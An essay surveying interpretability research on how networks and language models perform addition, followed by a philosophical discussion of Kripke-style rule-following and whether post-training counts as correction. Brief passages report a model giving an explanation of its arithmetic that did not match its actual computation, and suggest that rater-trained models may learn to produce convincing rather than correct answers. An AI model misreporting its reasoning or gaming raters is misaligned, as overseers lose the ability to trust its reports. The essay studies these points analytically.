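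The same method shows what happened during the long wait. At each checkpoint, they removed the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training sums. If the network relies on memorised sums, this should do little harm. They also kept only the five frequencies and measured how well the network did with those alone. Training fell into three phases:

- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** The network learns the training sums without using the five frequencies.
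- **Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400).** Removing the frequencies does more and more harm on the training sums, while the ordinary losses on both old and new sums stay flat.
- **Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000).** The weights shrink sharply, and the loss on new sums suddenly drops.

The circuit therefore forms well before the network's answers to new sums improve. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised solution as noise that interferes with the general one. For example, on a new sum, the circuit might score the right answer 3 points above the others while the memorising weights add arbitrary scores of up to 5 to other answers. The network would then usually be wrong.

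*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Once both fit the training sums, weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues also found that their networks never generalised without weight decay or similar regularisation, and that the delay before generalising disappeared with enough training data.

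Their measures use the five frequencies of the finished network, so nobody could have used them in advance to predict when it would generalise.

### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that give the same answers can get them in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) gave the name "clock" to the procedure that adds angles and found that some transformers use another one, which it called "pizza". Both start with numbers on circles. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), a pizza circuit then simply adds the two points as vectors:

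(cos wa, sin wa) + (cos wb, sin wb)

In the clock example, 9 is at (0, −1) and 5 is at (−0.87, 0.5). Their sum is (−0.87, −0.5), which points to seven o'clock, halfway between them. Doubling its angle of 210 degrees gives 420 degrees, or 60 after subtracting a full turn, which is two o'clock again. Attention no longer has to multiply, but a later layer has to double the angle. Yip and colleagues (2024) found that the neurons in such networks together double the angle by approximating an integral.

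The shortcut fails when the two inputs are opposite points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 4 are opposite, so a pizza circuit that adds their points gets (0, 0) and can't recover the answer. No two of 113 numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones add up to a very short vector, so the network has to rely on other frequencies for them. Researchers can tell pizza networks from clock networks by checking whether the score for the right answer depends on how far apart the inputs are, as it does only in pizza networks.

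A network can even manage without attention. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) analyses a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each with its own random phases φ₁ and φ₂. A unit computes

ReLU(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))

and adds this to the score for c with the weight cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). A single unit is a poor adder. But averaged over the random phases, its contribution comes to 0.135 · cos w(a + b − c), which is the clock's score, and everything else cancels. The paper proves that the probability of a right answer approaches 1 as the number of units grows. The proof shows that such weights would work, and training may still arrive at others. Another kind of network, which generates images, also groks modular addition with waves and the same identities, as *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports.

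Even if a network gets every sum right, we can't tell from its answers which procedure it uses, though the procedures have a lot in common in this task.

### Partial rules in language models

These small networks only did addition. Language models learn arithmetic from text along with everything else, and it is less clear that they use a single procedure.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, 1.5% of the total, were enough for most of the model's performance. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists the other types, including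 remainders, digit patterns and sums of two equal numbers.

A few such neurons can single out an answer. Suppose four neurons each add 1 to the score of every number in one group: numbers from 150 to 180, numbers from 140 to 160, even numbers, and numbers ending in 8. Then 158 scores 4 and every other number scores 3 or less. Without the second neuron, 158 ties with 168 and 178. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a bag of heuristics.

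Researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons by type of heuristic, then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy on prompts that fitted the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other prompts. The model still got most answers right because several heuristics support each answer.

The prompts the model got wrong had more neurons with matching heuristics than the prompts it got right, but not enough total support for the right answer. For example, a neuron that responds when the first number is even may respond to most even numbers but not to 226.

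In Pythia-6.9B, the final heuristics developed gradually, and Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that these had replaced an earlier mechanism. But their analysis started at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint where the model did arithmetic well, so they could have missed a memorising phase before that.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and reached a different conclusion. They propose that the models use a version of the clock. The activations for a number *a* are approximately a weighted combination of nine quantities: *a* itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The *a* term traces a line and each cosine-sine pair traces a circle, so together they form a kind of helix.

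To add 37 and 48 this way, a model can work on each circle separately, without carrying digits. The circle with period 10 gives 5 (the last digit of 7 + 8), the one with period 100 gives 85, the one with period 2 gives "odd", and the one with period 5 gives 0. The circle with period 100 would in principle be enough for this sum, but neighbouring numbers on it are less than 4 degrees apart. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* suggests that the circles with shorter periods help to separate them. For example, 84 and 85 are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

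Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by giving GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and then replacing that number's activations. Using the real activations for the right number raised the score of the right answer by 8.3 at the best layer. Using a nine-part helix fitted to the activations raised it by 7.2, compared with 6.1 for the nine directions along which the activations vary most. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the circles for addition. But the helix did worse than those nine directions for division and for multiplying by 1.5.

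In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to the last token, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the model computes the sum's helix from the other two, which is the step that would distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm or a bag of heuristics. The helix for the sum had less effect on the answers in Llama than in the other two models.

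### How far the two accounts conflict

Much of the conflict arises because researchers look at different scales. For example, a neuron that reads one point on the circle with period 10 will respond to results that end in 8, and a neuron that reads a slow wave will respond to a range such as 150 to 180. Researchers who study single neurons will therefore see heuristics where those who study all the neurons together see circles. They still dispute whether the neurons cover every input evenly, as a procedure would, or leave gaps. Nikankin and colleagues found gaps, because some neurons did not respond to every prompt that fitted their heuristic.

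Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP block, that help add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fall into groups, and each group computes the sum on a circle with a particular period.

They also transplanted activations between tasks. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer a question about months with "February". In the other direction, activations from "six months after August" made it complete a plain sum with 14, or sometimes 114. The two numbers share a position on every circle whose period divides 100, so we would expect this error if the circles encode the result. When the model got a month wrong, as it did for twenty months after October, the transplant still produced the correct sum (here, 30) in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly and made its error later.

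This kind of reuse is hard to explain if the model has separate patterns for each task. But the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size to steer the model's answers, and Goodfire calls the account compelling but incomplete.

The way a model splits numbers into tokens also affects what it learns. If a model writes 7,111 as "7" and "111", then to get the second token when adding 1,234 and 5,877, it has to add 234 and 877 and drop the thousand, which is addition modulo 1,000. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that circles appeared when answers took several tokens. When answers were a single token, several strategies worked, and the result depended on the optimiser. The circles in a language model may therefore be partly due to how it splits numbers into tokens, as well as to arithmetic.

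### A method and a different explanation

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimates the answer as near 92. Another computes the last digit exactly, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The model combines the two and answers 95. The estimate can be rough because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart.

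According to *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, Zhou and colleagues found a similar split in 2024, in which slow waves approximate the size of the answer and fast waves handle the remainders.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. This description didn't match how it had computed the answer. The model learned to give answers from text that contains sums and to explain them from text in which people explain sums, and predicting the next token doesn't require the explanation to match the computation. The explanation is therefore only weak evidence that the model used the schoolbook method, though it is good evidence that the model can describe it. If the model had written out the digits and carries one by one, the description could have been accurate, because each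 written step becomes input for the next.

The account of the two paths has limits. Lindsey and colleagues traced them in a simplified copy of the model, which replaces the neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and then tested their explanations by intervening on the model itself. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes.

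A language model that adds short numbers by estimating may still carry when it adds long ones, more as people do on paper. *Close enough?* also reports work by Wen and colleagues on long additions, such as those with ten digits. In their account, wrong digits tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal over a boundary.

### From stored cases to a general algorithm

We can arrange these mechanisms on a scale from stored cases, through overlapping heuristics, to a general algorithm. Three kinds of evidence help show where a network falls on it.

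| Evidence | Stored cases | Overlapping heuristics | General algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to new sums | Mostly wrong | Often right, with errors where support is weak | Right throughout the range |
| Effect of removing a part | Particular sums fail | Sums that share a pattern fail | Sums of every kind suffer |
| Use in other tasks | None | Some | Wherever the same operation is needed |

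The network that Nanda and colleagues studied moved from the first column to the third during training, at least on the first two kinds of evidence. Its algorithm works only for the numbers from 0 to 112, the only inputs the network can take, and a lookup table with 12,769 entries would give the same answers. What the network learned can still be called an algorithm because it uses only ten directions to produce all of those answers, including the 70% that were not in its training data.

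A network can also have parts in more than one column. Claude's path for the last digit could be a stored table of 100 digit pairs, but it applies to every sum of two whole numbers. The schoolbook method also relies on a memorised table of that size, and few people would deny that it is an algorithm.

Most of the evidence puts language models between the second and third columns, though steps within one task can differ in where they fall. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answers 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours when the interval is at most one cycle. Yet Feucht and colleagues found that it could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 12, 7 or 24. Its addition carries over from one task to another, but the step that turns 14 into February seems to work only for months.

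## Whether a network can be said to follow a rule

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds by rotating around a circle, which explains why it could answer sums that were not in its training data. This doesn't establish that the network follows the rule of addition, because someone who follows a rule can break it by mistake, and we can't tell from how a network arrives at its answers which of them would be mistakes.

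### Conforming, implementing and following

Behaviour conforms to a rule if it matches the rule, for whatever reason. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, imagine a random number generator that happens to print 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14. The sequence conforms to "add 2", but the generator is no more likely to print 16 next than any other number.

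A system implements a rule if a mechanism inside it makes its behaviour match the rule. A pocket calculator implements addition in this sense, and so does Nanda and colleagues' network. To follow a rule, a system must also be guided by it, and there must be a standard by which a step can be wrong. A pupil who is adding 2 and writes 13 after 10 has made a mistake, and will usually admit it when someone points it out.

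It is less clear what counts as a mistake by a machine. Tanswell and Berg report that Google's calculator gave 0 instead of 1 for 999,999,999,999,999 minus 999,999,999,999,998, which they attribute to the way it handles very large numbers. The program ran as written, but we call its answer a mistake because we wanted it to subtract.

Much of what people do with language seems to lie between implementing a rule and following it. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called this pattern-governed behaviour, and *Use theory of meaning and generative AI* (Janović and Babič, 2026) explains why he needed the idea. If children had to understand the rules of a language before they could learn it, they would need another language in which to understand them. Sellars's solution was that adults who already know the rules encourage some uses of language and discourage others, until the child goes from "It has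 been raining" to "The streets are wet" without thinking of any rule. The child has only a habit, but has it because the adults used the rule to judge what the child said.

In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to turn English verbs into the past tense. It learned to add "-ed" without storing a rule for doing so, and for a while it made errors like children's "comed". Pinker and Prince replied in 1988 that the network lacked the right kind of rule. It received only the sounds of verbs, for example, so it couldn't give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, point out that linguists had supplied the rule in advance, and the dispute was mostly about whether the network represented it. They ask instead what determines which rule a learner is supposed to have.

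### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke raised that question in 1982, in a book on Wittgenstein's remarks about rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, called quus:

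x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

In that case, 5 is the answer that fits what you meant all along. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild. But if it is false, some fact about you should make it false, and he argues that no candidate fact does.

Your past answers don't show whether you meant addition or quus, because they fit both functions. More answers wouldn't help, since the sceptic can always define quus to differ from addition at some larger number.

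Learning a general instruction, such as "count out both heaps, put them together and count the lot", doesn't settle which rule you follow, because the instruction can be interpreted in different ways. Perhaps "count" has always meant counting for small heaps and something else for large ones. If you explain "count" with a further instruction, the sceptic can reinterpret that one too.

A more promising reply is that you were disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. Kripke objects that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime, so a function that differs from addition only for those numbers fits your dispositions as well as addition does. Dispositions also include errors. Someone who regularly forgets to carry is disposed to give certain wrong sums, and if meaning were whatever a person is disposed to answer, those sums would be correct.

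Kripke concludes that no fact about an individual fixes which rule that individual follows. He rejects the further conclusion that words mean nothing as "insane and intolerable". His own solution appeals to the community, whose members check one another's answers.

Philosophers disagree about how demanding the standard for following a rule should be. On one view, if you mean addition by "plus", you ought to answer 125 when asked for 68 plus 57. Critics deny that meaning creates obligations, but nearly everyone accepts that it makes some answers correct and others incorrect. Even this weaker requirement raises a problem for networks, because something must still determine that the rule is addition rather than some other function.

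### What reading the weights adds

The sceptic grants that you have perfect memory and access to every fact about your mind and behaviour. Researchers have nearly that much access to a network, since they can read every weight and rerun any input.

For a small network, testing every input removes much of the doubt about past use. Nanda and colleagues' network accepts only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so a researcher can try them all. A language model's inputs are also finite, because it can take only a limited amount of text at once, but there are far too many to try. Looking inside such a model can rule out functions that no practical test would.

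*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A toy language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and how to combine them, while another has learned the 100 sentences separately. Both use the language in the same way. Evans argued that we could still tell them apart by examining their internal states, or by teaching them one sentence with a new name and testing whether they understand that name with the other nine predicates.

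Networks do sometimes diverge in this way after the same training. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of their output layer and the random order of the examples. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

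Some copies learned to use syntax, and others mostly checked whether the two sentences used the same words. Both strategies fit the training examples about equally well, much as plus and quus both fit your past sums. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss. Roughly, if we gradually changed the weights of a network in one group into those of a network in the other, the networks in between would perform worse. We can therefore tell from the weights which strategy a network uses. We call word-matching the wrong strategy because people set the task of judging whether one sentence follows from the other.

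Tanswell and Berg take such divergence as a reason not to rely on a model's proofs, however good its record. A model might get 2 + 2 right everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof. One could object that a human colleague might do the same. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows such errors are rare among them, whereas language models already make errors that nobody would predict. McCoy and colleagues' results support this reply, since even networks with nearly everything in common diverged. But researchers can examine a model's internal workings much more easily than a colleague's, which gives them evidence besides the model's record.

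Kripke's point about instructions applies differently to networks. A computer multiplies by a weight without anyone interpreting it, so the weights don't start a regress of interpretations. But weights are causes, and a cause can't be misapplied in the way an instruction can. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) argues that interpretability research will never reveal the rule for applying an expression, because that rule exists only in use. This is more plausible as a claim about which uses are correct. As a claim about prediction, it seems too pessimistic, because Nanda and colleagues' account of the circuit correctly predicts which changes to the network will ruin its answers.

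The blog post *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* points out that a model's written reasoning is also output, even though it looks more like an instruction. The post compares this to Lewis Carroll's story of a tortoise that accepts every statement of a logical rule but still refuses to draw the conclusion. A model can likewise state the rule for carrying digits and then fail to apply it.

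Errors are the hardest part of the argument for a network. Suppose someone trains a network to add numbers of up to three digits, and it gets every sum right. When the numbers are longer, it adds only the last three digits of each. We can call this function short addition.

| Sum | Addition | Quaddition | Short addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 30 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 | 125 |
| 2,468 + 1,357 | 3,825 | 5 | 825 |

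A researcher might find that no information about the fourth digit reaches the output. That would explain the answer 825, and the network's answer to 68 + 57 already rules out quaddition. But we could describe the same network, with the same weights, as adding badly or as doing short addition perfectly, and 825 is a mistake only under the first description.

Inspecting a network is more helpful when its errors are irregular. Suppose another network processes every column of a long sum in the same way, but noise occasionally disturbs a carry. If it gives the right sums once a researcher removes the noise, it seems natural to say that it adds and sometimes makes mistakes. A sceptic could still say that it perfectly computes a more complicated function that includes the wrong sums. As with misrepresentation, calling those sums errors means preferring the simpler description.

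Barman and colleagues propose testing whether a model has learned addition by giving it longer numbers than those in its training data. A model that has learned addition should keep its accuracy as numbers get longer, or lose it gradually as memory and precision run out. In their experiments, every model was almost perfect up to the longest numbers in its training data, but accuracy collapsed beyond them. They also examined six published ways to improve performance on longer numbers. Several helped, some a lot, but none eliminated the collapse.

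The models' abrupt failure on longer numbers is good evidence that they did not implement addition for numbers of every length, but weaker evidence about why. Barman and colleagues cite other work showing that success on longer numbers depends strongly on how a model encodes position. The models may therefore have failed because of how they represent the digits' positions, much as a person who adds flawlessly would fail if the page hid every digit after the tenth.

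People wouldn't pass a strict test either. According to the same blog post, o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, multiplied pairs of four-digit numbers perfectly but got only 69.2% right when one number had six digits and the other eight. A nine-year-old who could do the four-digit problems would pass a multiplication exam, and most adults would lose patience with the longer ones. We say the child follows the rule partly because we can watch her use a method that would work for numbers of any length.

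### Where a standard could come from

A standard that makes 825 a mistake has to come from outside the network's own behaviour. The **training objective** is an obvious candidate because it is exact, it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the finished network, and the network can fall short of it. In our example, however, addition and short addition agree on every training sum, so they have the same loss. We could extend the objective to longer sums by running the program that produced the training answers, but our reason for trusting that program would be that its programmers meant it to add.

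A language model's training objective also rewards matching the training text, even where the text is wrong. If 60% of the training texts that contain "7 × 8 =" continued with 54, the model would minimise its loss by giving 54 a probability of 0.6. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues more generally that pretraining penalises continuations only for being improbable given the preceding text, not for being false.

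If we appeal to the **designers' intentions**, we can say that the calculator adds, and that our network does too if its designers wanted addition. Kripke pointed out that a machine's parts can bend or melt, and that whether its output then counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer had in mind. But the same problem arises for the designer, since we can ask what makes it true that the designer had addition in mind and not quaddition. Intentions also cover very little of what a language model learns. Its developers want it to be accurate and helpful, but none of them decided how it should group animals.

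A standard might instead come from the function that training selected, which is the usual basis for saying that a network's activations can be wrong. This standard wouldn't depend on anyone's intentions. But selection works on a finite history. Training on three-digit sums favoured weights that produce sums, but the same weights also produce short sums, and the training gives no reason to prefer one description of their function. We could again choose the simpler description, but then the standard would depend on simplicity as well as on the training history.

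Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, adds that predicting missing words is a task about words, so pretraining is unlikely to give a model's internal states the function of tracking things in the world. He therefore looks for a standard in the words themselves, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan. On her account, a word survives because speakers and hearers both benefit when hearers respond to it in a regular way. That history gives the word its function, even when a particular speaker has nothing in mind. Grindrod argues that a language model has picked up on the factors that keep "bird" in use, and that these factors help explain why it produces the word. Its sentences about birds therefore mean something and can be false.

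This account explains well why we can call a model's sentence false, but it does less to show that the model follows a rule. A sentence in a book can also be false, even though the printing press followed no rule for using the words in it.

Kripke's own solution relies on a community that corrects its members. Other people accept that you mean addition if your answers generally agree with theirs, and they treat your occasional wrong answers as mistakes. This explains how someone with finite dispositions and bad habits can still be wrong by a shared standard. One objection is that a whole community can be wrong about a sum. Another is that its corrections are also finite, so the sceptic could ask whether it has been correcting people by plus or by quus. Kripke can answer that he is describing when people are entitled to say that someone means addition, not claiming that agreement makes an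 answer true.

Tinto (2026), in *Beyond Observable Performance*, draws on Kripke to argue that linguistic competence requires more than impressive performance. A competent speaker must also take part in the practice and be open to sanctions. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, develops a similar view using Robert Brandom's idea of scorekeeping, in which people in a conversation keep track of what others have committed themselves to and whether they are entitled to those commitments. If you tell a friend that a shop is open and it turns out to be shut, the friend can ask why you said so and may trust you less. A model's outputs enter this practice because people assess them, but on Fenoglio's account only people do the assessing and bear the responsibility.

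Models can monitor themselves to some extent, and a model that catches and corrects an error in its own sum seems to treat the answer as open to criticism. Fenoglio replies that such abilities are causal, whereas having a commitment depends on one's position among others, like holding an office, so no behaviour can establish it. This protects his argument from new evidence about what models can do, but it also means that looking inside a model can't support it. If institutions changed so that models could hold such a position, the verdict might change even though the models had not, and Fenoglio leaves open whether this could happen.

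### Whether post-training is correction

Post-training is the part of a language model's history that most resembles correction, because it uses people's ratings of the model's answers. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* argues that this introduces a new kind of standard. Raters mark answers down for being false or incoherent, so training selects against such answers for that reason.

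*Represented but misread* (2026) gives an example of how later training can change a model's answers without changing what it encodes. Two models that had only been pretrained, OLMo 2 and Apertus, judged negated statements such as "Paris is not in Italy". Probes distinguished the true statements from the false ones perfectly, but both models almost always answered "False". OLMo 2's answers reflected the truth only weakly (d′ = 0.80, where 0 means no relation), and Apertus answered "True" more often for false statements than for true ones (d′ = −0.88). Training on example answers corrected both models' answers, and the probes stayed just as accurate.

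If people often write "False" after negated statements, the models' earlier answers may have been good predictions of text, even though they were wrong for someone asking a question. This training taught the models to apply to a new task a distinction they already encoded. Two other pretrained models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, did not need it because they already judged the negated statements perfectly.

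Grindrod doubts that post-training can determine whether a model means something, because it adds relatively little to a model that already produces impressive text. But the size of a training stage seems a poor guide to whether it can make that difference. Someone who has spoken a language for twenty years can learn in an afternoon what counts as perjury, which adds a new standard but hardly improves their grammar.

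Ratings are also finite, which is a more serious problem. If raters can't tell a correct proof from a convincing one, their ratings will favour both, and a model trained on them may learn to produce whatever convinces raters. Correction also runs mostly from developers to models, whereas a child whose parents correct her will later correct other children, and sometimes her parents. Developers do use models to grade other models, but they choose the grading instructions and can discard the grades.

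Barman and colleagues observe that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model is tested against a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. Users do correct models in conversation, and a model may change its answer, but its weights usually stay the same, so the next user may get the same mistake.

Post-training fits Sellars's description of pattern-governed behaviour well, because people who know a standard shape the model's responses by applying it, and the model doesn't need to represent it as a standard. Post-training fits rule-following less well, at least if a follower must also be able to hold others to the rule or challenge a correction.

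### Learning from records and taking part

Wittgenstein suggested that in most cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. This makes language models look like good candidates for meaning what they write, since they learn from an enormous record of use. The philosopher Paul Horwich developed a version of this idea that suits language models particularly well. As Janović and Babič explain it, a word gets its meaning from a regularity in when people accept sentences containing it. The regularity is idealised, like the gas laws, so it allows for exceptions. A speaker only has to use the word in a way that overlaps enough with the community's use, and doesn't need any special inner state.

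By this standard, a model whose use of "bird" is close enough to ours means the same by it, and we could say that it implicitly follows the same rule. Someone who accepts Horwich's account can therefore dismiss much of what Tinto and Fenoglio ask for. The account's weak point is its idealisation. To derive a law with exceptions from what people actually accept, we have to decide which responses are exceptions, and we faced the same decision with 825.

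A written record also leaves out much of what Wittgenstein meant by use. In one of his examples, a builder calls out "Slab!" and an assistant brings a slab. A transcript would contain the word but not the slab, and Grindrod notes that this makes a body of text an impoverished record. Sellars distinguished moves within language from the steps that lead into and out of it. In Janović and Babič's examples, a person takes a step in by saying "cable car" on seeing one, and a step out by getting off the tracks when someone shouts a warning. A model trained only on text learns to predict descriptions of both without doing either. Models that take images or operate other programs do some of each, so the limitation is a matter of degree.

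Training text also includes corrections, such as errata and replies in online forums. A model trained on a forum argument can predict that a correction will follow an arithmetic mistake, but only the person who made the mistake was held accountable for it.

Grindrod uses another of Evans's ideas to describe what models can still do. Evans distinguished a name's producers, who know its bearer directly and can add to or correct what others say about it, from its consumers, who rely on what they have heard. Everyone alive today is a consumer of "Aristotle", and we still succeed in talking about him. Grindrod argues that language models use names in the full sense, but only as consumers, and that they depend on people to keep the information tied to its object. If a restaurant moves, a model with no newer information will keep giving the old address, and someone who has been to the new one has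 to correct it.

Taking part also gives speakers a say in what the rule becomes. Durt's *From Calculus to Language Game* distinguishes rigid rule-following, in which a system transforms symbols without needing to understand them, from creative rule-following, which involves understanding and draws on people's bodies and culture. Existing uses of the word "driving" may not settle whether someone sitting in a self-driving car is driving. A model can generate an answer, and people may come to accept it. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes teachers who adopt a model's phrases for assessment criteria and eventually write them into the rubrics they use to mark students' work. In such cases, a frequent phrase becomes a norm only because people adopt it and begin using it to correct one another.

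Networks can also learn to communicate by acting together, with very little human language to learn from. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of agents on a task in which each had access only to its own state but needed information about its partner's. With seven tokens and ten steps per round, the agents developed signals for their states. When the environment echoed their messages back, they also learned to detect when an echo differed from the message they had tried to send. This resembles Wittgenstein's builder and his assistant more than text prediction does, because a misleading signal can make both agents fail at the task. But the experimenters' reward determined what counted as success, and the agents had no way to question it.
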